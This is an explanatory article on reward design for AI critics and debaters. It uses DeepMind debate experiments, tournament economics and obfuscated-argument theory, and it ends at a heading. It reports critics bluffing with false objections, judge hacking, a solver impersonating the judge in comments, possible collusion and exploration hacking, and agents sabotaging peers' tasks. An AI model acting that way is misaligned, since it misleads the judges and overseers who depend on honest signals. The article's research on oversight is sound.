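# Do rank-based rewards make AI critics and debaters sabotage each other or raise spurious objections?

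## How critics and debaters are rewarded, and what counts as sabotage

AI systems increasingly do work that the people responsible for them cannot fully check. Some oversight methods add a second AI system, either a critic that looks for errors in the first system's answer or a debater that argues against it before a judge. Developers compute rewards from the judge's verdict and train the models on them. In many of these designs, one side gains what the other loses, as in sales contests and promotion races. Economists have long argued that people in such contests damage their rivals as well as work harder. How far AI critics and debaters do the same is an open question.

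*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this arrangement from a training run at Google DeepMind. A language model, the solver, was asked which values of x make log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one times a fixed ratio. The solver wrote y for log₂ x, reduced the condition to y² − 4y − 12 = 0 and got y = 6 or y = −2, so x = 64 or x = 1/4. It put both values back into the sequence and they worked. A second copy of the same model, acting as critic, said the solution was wrong because the solver had handled the case of a zero first term inconsistently, and so had not shown that 64 and 1/4 were the only possibilities. That was false, since the solver had tested the case separately and correctly ruled it out. The judge, a weaker model, worked through the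 algebra, dismissed the objection and voted for the solver.

The judge votes eight times, independently, on each exchange. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A critic can therefore gain from raising a false objection to a correct answer even if most votes still go to the solver, because each vote the critic wins adds an eighth of a point to its reward.

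In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A bluff that wins votes will therefore become more common, whether or not anything in the model resembles a wish to win.

### Why overseers want critics

Removing critics would prevent them from bluffing, but it would also weaken the solver's incentive to be right. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, compares a solver without critics to a physicist paid by how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has reason to be lazy or wrong, provided the layperson can't tell. A solver has the same incentive when its judge is weaker than it is.

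A critic helps because checking one specific objection can be much easier than checking a whole answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced this idea, and its clearest example is counting primes. Suppose the solver states how many primes there are below about a million, which the judge cannot verify. The solver must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and the critic picks a false one. The solver then splits that half, the critic picks again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to add the counts and test that one number for primality. If the solver's original count was true, the critic cannot force a win.

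When Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics problems in free text, the debater defending the wrong answer could often dodge questions, pretend to misunderstand them or change the subject. The team then required debaters to pick one contested claim and settle the whole debate on it, but some debaters reinterpreted their own claims whenever it suited them.

A critic is also no use if it knows no more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics that they had not trained for debate. In three pairings of models, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and its help brought the judge's performance to within three percentage points of its own. In two other pairings the critic had no such advantage and the judge gained nothing. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly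 endorsed wrong answers and much less often invented objections. That is a reason to suspect training when a trained critic does invent objections, though other models might do so even before being trained for debate.

### Four ways to reward a critic

A reward is rank-based if it depends on how an agent places against others rather than on how good its work is. Two of the four schemes below are rank-based.

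Under a bounty scheme, the critic earns a fixed reward whenever a judge or validator accepts that it has found an error. *RLAC* (2025), a method for training models on open-ended writing and coding tasks, has the critic name one requirement that the solver's answer may fail to meet. An outside validator, such as a program that runs the critic's proposed test on the solver's code, then returns a 1 or a 0. A bounty is not rank-based in itself, since ten critics could all earn it. *RLAC* does set critic and solver against each other, because the same result trains both, but persuasive wording has little effect because the validator decides the result. If the bounty depended on a judge's opinion instead, a persuasive false objection could also earn it.

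**The constant-sum split.** Two-player debate works this way. The basic protocol of Irving and colleagues has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each agent maximises its own probability of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

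Kenton and colleagues use an asymmetric version in which only the solver proposes an answer and the critic attacks it, with the r and 1 − r split described above. Both versions are rank-based. Economists call a contest that pays by order of finish a tournament, and a two-player debate is one because each player wins by finishing ahead of the other. The prize spread, the difference between what the winner and loser receive, is a full point when the judge's votes are unanimous, however good or bad the loser's work was.

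Kenton and colleagues, however, tell the judge to decide whether the solver's final answer is correct, not who argued better. A judge that never erred would hold the solver to a fixed standard, and nothing the critic wrote could change r. The two models compete only to the extent that their arguments can change the verdict. This can happen with weak judges, which are also the ones that need a critic.

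**Ranking by peers.** When more than two agents compete, they can rank each other, so each agent influences the others' scores. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) describes a system with no central judge, in which every model answers the question and ranks the candidate answers, and a voting procedure combines the rankings into one. The system is meant for evaluating models rather than training them, but a developer could base rewards on the combined ranking. A larger group can also compete in front of an outside judge. In one version of *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), a framework for studying how agents behave under extreme competitive pressure, a judge evaluates the proposals and gives public feedback each round.

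Under an **absolute standard**, the developer rewards each agent against a fixed measure, whatever the others do. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and rewarded the critic for labelling each answer correct or incorrect in agreement with the answer key. Such a critic gains nothing by attacking a correct answer. This method requires an answer key, but overseers turn to critics mainly for tasks that don't have one. Mathematics problems are useful for experiments because they do have answer keys.

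### Relative scores without rivals

A reward formula can compare attempts without creating any way for one to sabotage another. Many reinforcement learning methods have the model answer the same question several times and score each attempt by its own reward minus the group's mean, rᵢ − r̄. Subtracting the mean makes training more stable. If six of eight attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other two earn 0, the mean is 0.75, so each correct attempt scores +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. Each attempt would score higher if the others did worse, but the model writes each one separately, without seeing the others or being able to change them. Nothing the model writes in one attempt can therefore raise that attempt's score except by increasing its own reward.

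Kenton and colleagues also tested a borderline case, in which they showed the judge two solutions from separate attempts and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. This is a tournament, but neither attempt sees the other's solution, so the most a solution could do against its competitor was claim that it must be wrong. The solver still learned to exploit the judge, and did so faster than when the judge scored solutions one at a time, because the judge's preferences tracked things other than correctness. This is judge hacking, which means winning reward through the judge's errors instead of through better work, and it can happen without a rival.

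Sabotage requires more than a relative reward. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of AI agents working side by side, identifies three conditions for it: a reward that falls when a peer succeeds, an agent that can see it is losing, and an available action that turns the peer's lead into the agent's own. In a debate, that action is raising an objection.

### Three kinds of harm

People use "sabotage" loosely for several things a critic or debater might do when its rewards are badly designed. These behaviors damage different things, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

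*Spurious objections* are criticisms that a critic raises because they may win reward, even though they are false or too trivial to bear on the verdict. The attack on x = 64 and x = 1/4 was false. Kenton and colleagues also saw critics quibble over the wording of a problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers, which occasionally earned them a fraction of the reward. If the judge gives in to a spurious objection, it rules that a correct answer is wrong, which is called a false rejection.

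*Marking a rival down* is possible only when a contestant also scores. Under a peer-ranking scheme, for example, where models rank one another's answers, a model can recognise that a rival's answer is the best and still place it last. It doesn't need to make an argument or fool a judge, so better judges would not help.

*Damaging a rival's work* means interfering with the work itself, not just its score. The agents in *Permitted but Unauthorized* had ordinary tools that could also act on a peer's task, and some used them against the peer without authorization. In one setting, 43 of 44 such violations came while the offending agent was shut out of a slot it needed. None of the agents had instructions to misbehave. A critic that can only write text for a judge cannot interfere with a rival's task in this way, so evidence about agents with shared tools applies only partly to debate.

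Strictly defined, sabotage is action that lowers a rival's output or measured score without improving one's own work. Marking down a rival's work and damaging it both qualify. Objections are harder to classify, because the critic is supposed to lower the solver's score whenever the answer is wrong. In another exchange from the DeepMind experiments, the solver had to find the minimum of an expression and chose the lowest value its algebra seemed to allow. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that no positive numbers could produce that value, and the judge rightly ruled against the solver. The reward rule counts only votes, so it treats this critic and the bluffing one alike. They differ in whether the objection was true and mattered to the answer. A model can also raise a spurious objection by mistake, even without a rival, so a count of bad objections does not by itself measure sabotage.

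### Three views of the cause

Economists have a good deal of theory for this sort of problem, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, would like them to apply it. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, includes the question of which assumptions make debate protocols fail. It also warns against borrowing results too quickly. Carroll showed in 2015 that a linear contract is best for an employer who does not know what actions a worker can take, but the proof assumes that the worker cannot severely harm the employer, for example through corporate sabotage. UK AISI does not want to make that assumption about AI agents.

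Views differ on whether rank-based rewards themselves cause critics and debaters to sabotage each other and raise spurious objections, or whether another part of the design is at fault. Those who blame rank reason that when reward depends on place, pulling a rival down is worth as much as doing better, and a wider prize spread makes it worth more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a 2026 post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, are less worried about a lying critic, which they liken to a defence attorney, because developers deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Irving and colleagues' central claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", also offers some reassurance. A third view blames objections that earn reward without anyone checking them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) supports this view, since adding a second check on a proof-checking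 model's findings largely stopped it from reporting imaginary errors.

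## The case that rank-based rewards breed sabotage

The argument that rank itself causes sabotage comes from labour economics, where it began as an objection to a theory that favoured contests. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) set out that theory to explain why companies pay so many people by rank. A vice-president who becomes president may have their salary tripled overnight without becoming three times as skilled. Lazear and Rosen treat the president's salary as a prize, which makes everyone lower down work harder for a chance of winning it, even if the president is no more productive than before.

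They showed that, if workers don't mind risk, a contest with the right prizes produces the same effort as paying each worker the value of what they make. A contest can also be cheaper to run, since the employer needs to know only who did better, not by how much. And if a supervisor is too harsh or too lenient with everyone, the error cancels out when the supervisor compares two workers. These advantages also appeal to people overseeing AI systems. A judge who couldn't grade an answer might still be able to tell which of two debaters has the better argument.

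Workers in this model can win only by working. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) pointed out that workers can also harm each other. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) survey the later research in *Sabotage in Contests* and give the example of Microsoft in the 2000s, where managers ranked employees against their colleagues. One engineer there reported that people openly sabotaged each other's efforts, partly by withholding information.

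### Why a contest rewards effort and sabotage alike

Suppose two workers, i and j, compete for a promotion. Each chooses an amount of effort, e, and an amount of sabotage, s. Effort raises a worker's own output, and sabotage lowers the other's. Luck, written ε, also plays a part, so worker i's output is

qᵢ = eᵢ − sⱼ + εᵢ

The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂. Worker i wins if qᵢ is greater than qⱼ, which after rearranging means

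(eᵢ + sᵢ) − (eⱼ + sⱼ) > εⱼ − εᵢ

Here, a worker's effort and sabotage affect the chance of winning only through their sum, so a unit of either raises it equally.

To see how much a unit is worth, let G(x) be the probability that the difference in luck, εⱼ − εᵢ, is less than x, and let g be the corresponding density, which measures how quickly that probability rises with x. Worker i's expected payoff is then

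W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) · G(eᵢ + sᵢ − eⱼ − sⱼ) − the cost of eᵢ and sᵢ

An extra unit of effort or sabotage adds (W₁ − W₂) · g to this before costs. If the two workers are equally able, they make the same choices, so the gap between them is zero and the gain per unit, D, is the prize spread times g(0). The density g(0) is high when contests tend to be so close that a little more effort or sabotage decides them.

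Each worker adds effort until one more unit would cost D, and does the same with sabotage. Both workers refrain from sabotage only if even the first unit would cost more than it gains.

The case against rank-based rewards rests on a comparison with another scheme in Lazear and Rosen's paper. In that scheme, a worker receives the higher payment for any output above a fixed standard. With the right standard and payments, this produces the same effort as a contest between workers, but hurting a colleague doesn't help a worker meet the standard. The scheme requires the employer to measure output well enough to set the standard and apply it.

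### A worked example

Let effort cost e²/2 and sabotage cost k·s²/2, where k says how expensive sabotage is compared with effort. The cost of one more unit is then e for effort and k·s for sabotage. Setting each equal to D gives

e = D and s = D/k

If each unit of output is worth 1, the surplus per worker, meaning output minus the costs of effort and sabotage, is

D − D/k − D²/2 − D²/(2k)

The surplus is largest at D = (k − 1)/(k + 1). When sabotage is three times as burdensome as effort (k = 3), the best D is 0.5. If sabotage were impossible, the best D would be 1.

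| D | Effort | Sabotage | Output | Surplus | Surplus if sabotage were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

An employer who set prizes as if nobody would cheat would choose D = 1 and lose the entire surplus. Output would still be higher than at any smaller D in the table, so the mistake would be hard to spot from output alone. The surplus is lost to the workers' costs, which the employer has to make up in pay to keep them.

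This reasoning underlies Lazear's main result, that some narrowing of the pay gap is efficient when firms pay by relative performance. In the laboratory, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found more effort and more sabotage at wider wage spreads. But narrowing the gap also reduces effort, and at D = 0.5 workers put in half as much as at D = 1.

Things get worse as sabotage gets easier. At k = 1, each worker destroys as much as the other produces, so it is best not to hold a contest. In *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004) study aggressive workers, or "hawks", who find sabotage easier than productive effort. When two hawks compete, their output is negative, which the paper attributes to its simple production function. When a hawk competes with a "dove", who finds productive effort easier than sabotage, the dove does a great deal of work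 and the hawk destroys all of it. The dove's small amount of sabotage cancels the hawk's small amount of work, so both end with an output of zero.

The example depends on effort and sabotage having separate costs, so that doing more of one doesn't make the other harder. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) analyzes the case where cost depends only on the total of effort and sabotage. That total is then the same as it would be if sabotage were impossible, so each unit of sabotage replaces a unit of effort. A debater with a word limit is closer to this second case, because words used to attack the other side can't be used to explain the debater's own answer.

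### What changes the amount of sabotage

In the worked example, doubling the prize spread doubles both effort and sabotage, so sabotage stays at 1/k of effort. This proportion need not hold in general. Amegashie describes a two-stage model from 2012 in which, up to a certain point, a larger prize raises only productive effort, and beyond that point raises only sabotage.

More luck in the outcome weakens the incentive to sabotage. If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), so doubling σ halves the reward for both effort and sabotage. An employer can restore the effort by widening the prize spread, but that restores the sabotage as well. Contestants also have more reason to sabotage when they are evenly matched. If one leads by two standard deviations of the difference in luck, an extra unit of effort or sabotage gains only about a seventh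 as much as in an even contest.

*Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000), a study of lobbying, argues that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it is more likely when there are few contestants. Lobbyists who improve their own case gain on every rival, while those who damage one rival gain only on that rival, and all the other contestants benefit from the damage without contributing to it.

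*Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) shows that with n equally placed contestants, a unit of sabotage against one rival is worth 1/(n − 1) as much as a unit of effort. In the worked example, with D held at 0.5 and k at 3, each worker's total sabotage falls from 0.17 with two contestants to 0.04 with five. The employer can then use much stronger incentives. With five contestants, the best D is about 0.9, and the surplus per worker is 0.41 instead of 0.17. Adding contestants doesn't help if a single act can hurt every rival at once, because the saboteur then gains on all of them.

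In larger contests, contestants can also choose whom to attack. When the winner takes the whole prize, sabotaging a weak rival seldom changes who comes first, because that rival would probably have lost anyway. Münster shows that contestants therefore direct more sabotage at rivals with higher expected output. In the simplest version of the model, this gives everyone the same chance of winning. With two able contestants and a third whose costs are two and a half times theirs, all three can end up with a one-in-three chance. The most able people may then prefer not to enter.

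Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also finds that abler people suffer more attacks and may not have the best chance of promotion. Chen's model differs in assuming that each further attack on the same person does less damage than the last, so the contestant with the highest expected output does not always suffer most. Hsueh finds that offering several prizes can redirect sabotage toward weaker opponents. When all but one contestant will win something, the easiest way to avoid coming last is to make sure a weaker contestant finishes last.

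With only two contestants, each can sabotage only the other, but ability can still affect which one does so. Chowdhury and Gürtler report a model by Deutscher and colleagues in which the less able player gains less from honest effort and so turns to sabotage instead.

### From the office to the debate

In a two-player debate, the smallest possible contest, the attacker receives the entire benefit of an attack, so Konrad's dilution doesn't apply. The prize spread can also be as large as the reward scale allows, as it is under Kenton and colleagues' constant-sum split when the judge's votes are unanimous. Deutscher and colleagues' model adds a reason to worry about the debater who is wrong. Carefully explaining a wrong answer isn't much use, so that debater has more to gain from attacking the other side.

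A pure critic is an even more extreme case because it has no answer of its own to improve. The eᵢ term drops out of the output equation, so the critic can increase its reward only by lowering the solver's score. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention a human equivalent from the 1890s. John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen who didn't have to sell anything and instead followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop, talking customers into cancelling their orders.

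When several models compete before a judge or rank one another, dilution should protect them somewhat, but the best answer becomes the natural target. This is awkward for an oversight method, because the overseer is looking for the best answer. Münster's worry that good contestants will stay away doesn't apply, because models don't decide whether to enter a contest.

The cost of sabotage is harder to translate to AI critics. A person has to take the trouble to do it and hide it, risks punishment, and may feel bad about it. None of this applies to a critic in training unless the developer builds it into the reward. The closest equivalent is the reward the critic gives up by using its limited words on an objection that fails, and when the answer is correct, it usually gives up very little. That suggests a low k, for which the model predicts more sabotage.

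However, the surplus in the worked example counts the workers' effort as a loss, and an overseer has little reason to count a model's effort, apart from the cost of computing. If only output matters, the quantity to maximize is D − D/k, which rises with D when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. No intermediate prize spread is best any more, and whether a wider spread raises output depends on whether useful work or sabotage is the easier way to win.

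A weak judge can do more than add noise to the contest. In Lazear and Rosen's model, nobody can influence luck. A judge that votes more or less at random on hard questions adds this kind of luck, which weakens the incentive to do anything at all. A judge that tends to believe confident statements is worse, because a critic can learn to make them, which in the model's terms means that sabotage takes less effort.

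### True and false attacks

The analogy with the office is weakest when applied to valid criticism. A salesman who wrecks a colleague's orders hurts the company, but a critic that finds a real mistake in a solver's answer is doing its job for the overseer. If a model of sabotage counted both as harm, it would imply that critics should be removed altogether.

Economists have noticed that some attacks are useful, though they have given this little attention. Chowdhury and Gürtler observe that exposing a political opponent's lies counts as sabotage by the usual definition, but it informs voters and gives politicians less reason to lie next time. More generally, discouraging contestants' efforts is a gain when those efforts are wasteful. Their example is an employee who lobbies the boss for a promotion instead of doing the job well. A solver whose answers only look right to a weak judge is doing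 much the same, and a critic that keeps this from being rewarded is useful even though it produces nothing itself.

The model therefore needs two kinds of attack. Let the critic choose an amount t of true objections, at cost a·t²/2, and an amount f of false ones, at cost b·f²/2. The judge's votes are all that count toward the reward, so a unit of either kind that moves the votes equally is worth the same D. The critic will raise D/a true objections and D/b false ones. If a true objection is worth v to the overseer and a false one does harm h, the overseer's net gain is

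D · (v/a − h/b)

The prize spread affects only D, so it changes the size of this number but not whether it is positive. A smaller spread reduces false and true objections in the same proportion. So Lazear's advice to compress the rewards is less obviously right for an overseer than for a firm. Whether the critic is worth having depends on how much harder it is to win votes with a false objection than with a true one. This ratio, b/a, must exceed h/v.

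This fails when the answer is correct. A correct answer contains no real mistakes, so t is zero whatever the critic does, and every objection is spurious. Suppose a judge upholds nine in ten true objections and one in ten false ones. On a wrong answer, a critic earns 0.9 on average by pointing out the real mistake and only 0.1 by making one up, so rank-based reward favours honesty. On a correct answer, an honest critic concedes and gets nothing, while a bluffing critic still averages 0.1, so rank-based reward favours bluffing.

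The second case matters more as the solver improves. If the solver gets 50 of 100 questions right, the judge upholds 45 true objections and 5 false ones. If the solver gets 90 right, the judge upholds 9 of each, so half of the answers it rejects are correct, even though neither the judge nor the critic has become worse.

False rejections also weaken the solver's incentive to be right, much as workers who expect sabotage put in less effort. With the judge just described and a critic that finds every mistake, the solver wins 90% of the time when it is right and 10% when it is wrong, so being right adds 0.8 of a point to its expected reward. If critics got better at bluffing and the judge accepted four in ten false objections, being right would add only 0.5.

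## The case that a dishonest critic does little harm

Even when the judge in the last example accepts four in ten false objections, the solver still earns more on average for a right answer (0.6) than for a wrong one (0.1). Researchers who want to keep debate adversarial rely on that difference. They expect a reply to expose most false objections, point out that nobody deploys the critic, and worry that less adversarial rewards would let the two models hide each other's mistakes.

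### Why honesty should win

Irving and colleagues claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell, and illustrate this with a debate about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. Each debater picks the point that hurts the other side most, so the judge never hears every fact. A false objection is a poor choice because the next statement can expose it.

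In the mathematical version, the solver wins a two-step debate if it has an answer x for which the judge sides with it after any objection y, true or false. Longer debates add replies and counter-replies. With perfect players, they allow a judge who can make only quick checks to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

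This result concerns which side wins, and we can infer little from it about how the loser behaves. If the answer is correct and the solver plays perfectly, the critic loses whether it bluffs or concedes, so bluffing becomes the better strategy if the judge makes even occasional mistakes. The original protocol also lets both debaters give the same answer and compete to support it best, but the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained doesn't have that option.

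Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image and classified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to commit to one false label at the start, and to 74.4% if it didn't. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, so it had much less freedom than a critic writing free text.

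Debates between people were less encouraging. Barnes and colleagues found that judges did not reliably reach the right answer in physics debates, even when they were very smart, motivated and spent about an hour on one. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack a misleading framing of the problem than when they made a case of their own. To stop debaters from reinterpreting their claims, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since, and the judge can use any inconsistency as evidence. Human debaters needed teammates to stand in for the copies, but a developer can save real copies of a model.

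The solver also needs a chance to reply. In Kenton and colleagues' main design, the critic speaks last, so the judge has to see through a bluff without the solver's help. Giving the solver a rebuttal helped when the judge was weak but made no difference with their standard judge.

Finally, both models have to play well, and they may not keep doing so throughout training. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies because they no longer see any, and are then rewarded for lying again.

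### The critic as a defence lawyer

Kenton and colleagues would count a debate as working correctly even if the critic lied throughout, provided that the solver learned to give correct answers. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, and think it should attack the answer as hard as it can whether or not the answer is right. The critic has an advantage because it sees the answer before choosing its attack. They regard this as partly a good thing, since the solver has to produce an answer that can withstand any attack.

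Their best evidence comes from a run in which they weakened the judge and told both models to mislead. The critic invented arithmetic errors, the judge believed the critic, and its verdicts got worse. Yet the solver's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

The solver learns from the difference between what right and wrong answers earn, so the judge can make many mistakes as long as right answers earn more on average. Suppose the judge errs at random on a fraction e of debates. A right answer then earns 1 − e on average and a wrong one earns e, a difference of 1 − 2e. At e = 0.3 the difference is 0.4, so the solver learns more slowly but in the same direction. In a sketch of how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, UK AISI likewise expects the judge's random errors to average out over training and worries only about systematic ones.

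Bluffing is likely to cause systematic errors. Suppose the right answer to some question is surprising, and the judge accepts a false objection to it four times in ten. A tempting wrong answer fits what the judge already believes, so the judge upholds a true objection to it only three times in ten. The solver then earns an average of 0.6 for the right answer and 0.7 for the wrong one, and training will teach it the wrong one. The judge could still be right on most other questions, so the problem would not show up in its overall accuracy.

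For a critic to work like a defence lawyer, it also has to be able to lose. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of critiques, the critic won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the solver does, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the solver can't learn to prefer right ones. A word limit fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it may also keep the critic from explaining subtle errors. Their critics were also not much like good lawyers, since they wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

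Another problem with saying that nobody deploys the critic is that the solver and the critic in these experiments are the same model with different instructions. Training that makes the critic a better bluffer therefore also changes the model that the developer deploys. Kenton and colleagues worry that a model which learns to cheat on coding tests may become more willing to cheat in general, and the same worry seems reasonable for a model that learns to bluff a judge. The early evidence is mixed. A solver trained without a critic learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. Their debate-trained solver didn't, but like the other solver, it still relied on mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Training two separate models would avoid this concern but require twice the memory.

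The argument also doesn't cover cases where people read the critic's output. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes run full debates after deployment to catch bad behaviour by the solver, and in those debates the critic's lies would matter in themselves.

### Why not reward the two models together?

Irving and colleagues rejected the idea of discouraging lies by rewarding both models when both are honest, because the developer has no independent measure of honesty. Two models that share a reward could agree on statements that sound consistent but are false.

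Suppose the solver gives a wrong answer that wins 80% of the judge's votes if the critic says nothing, and 30% if the critic explains the mistake. If both models receive the solver's share, the critic earns 0.8 by keeping quiet and 0.3 by speaking. Under a constant-sum split, the critic receives the remaining share, so it earns 0.2 by keeping quiet and 0.7 by speaking. The two rewards then always add up to 1, so the models can't both gain from a deal, even by trading favours across many debates.

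However, this assumes that the models have no goal except reward. Kenton and colleagues accept that models which are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that don't collude, and to use training that "locally precludes collusion". If the critic usually stays silent but occasionally points out a flaw, the attempts in which it does so get more reward and become more common. This works only if the critic sometimes points out a flaw. UK AISI says that nobody yet knows how to robustly rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it.

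The collusion argument is a good reason not to give the models a shared reward, but a weaker reason for a constant-sum split, since a critic rewarded for each confirmed error would also lose reward by keeping quiet. Kenton and colleagues tried a less strict contest that allowed draws in preliminary experiments, and it worked no better than training without a critic. This is some evidence for the constant-sum split, but only against one alternative.

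### Flaws that nobody can find

So far the honest side has always been able to say what is wrong, but Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a class of arguments for which it can't. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that some step must therefore be wrong, but neither can find that step with a reasonable amount of effort.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that cryptographers built to be hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could always pick out a false one could use the answers to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

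Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that, as far as either side can tell, has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. It is claim 1 if A is false and claim 2 if A is true. The debater then splits each claim the same way, using new statements with even odds of being true. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false. A judge who checks one claim at random will find the flaw about once in a thousand debates. Barnes and Christiano thought dishonest debaters could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

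A critic who says "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't tell you where" is right about an obfuscated argument, but could raise the same objection spuriously against a long, correct proof. If the judge insists that the critic locate the mistake, obfuscated arguments win, but otherwise a critic can defeat any long argument without finding anything wrong with it. The PSPACE result avoids this problem only by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw.

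Debaters could write out their arguments in full for someone to check, but this is practical only for short arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when an AI's own reasoning is short, the version a person can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the critic a different job. The solver becomes a "prover", which defends its answer, and the critic becomes an "estimator", which says how likely each part of the defence is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

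1. The prover breaks its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats. Along the way, the prover earns a reward if it correctly predicts how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its earlier ones.
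5. In the last round, human judgement settles whether the remaining claim is true. The prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses that amount if it named the wrong one.

The estimator receives the opposite of the prover's reward, so the two still compete, but the estimator now loses reward for unfounded doubt. If it gives a true claim a probability of 0.3 in the last round and the prover says this is too low, the prover gains 0.7 and the estimator loses 0.7. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, by contrast, a critic that bluffs and fails does no worse than one that concedes.

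The estimator can also handle a flaw it can't find. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator reports that one is false, which gives each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true. If the prover picks one for the last round and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the gains from lying small. The computation in their construction grows steeply with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay low.

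Honest provers are harder to protect. Suppose an honest prover has a proof with ten essential steps. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is false, give each step a 0.9 probability of being true, and so reject the whole proof while being only slightly wrong about any single step. The guarantee for honest provers therefore holds only if they know the answers to their own subclaims and their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ·ε of being wrong. For the ten-step proof, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies in a large set find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

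An honest prover is then guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth to which the debate breaks the claim down. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 this minimum is 1/256, and with ρ = 10 it is 1/10,000. Even in theory, a delicate argument provides only a very weak reward signal for training.

Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plainer account of the protocol, praised the technical work but said that it doesn't solve the original examples. Those examples require telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and one can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree that the protocol will reject some correct arguments, and consider this the safer mistake. An overseer will still see correct arguments rejected, now because of the protocol's rules as well as a critic's bluffing. Irving added in the same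 discussion that the estimator has to know what the prover knows, so the protocol may fail if the prover is a much stronger model.

The proof also does not show that training would find a good estimator. It constructs one using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always faces a strong opponent. An earlier version of the theory defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three new authors found and fixed the error.

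### A first attempt at training

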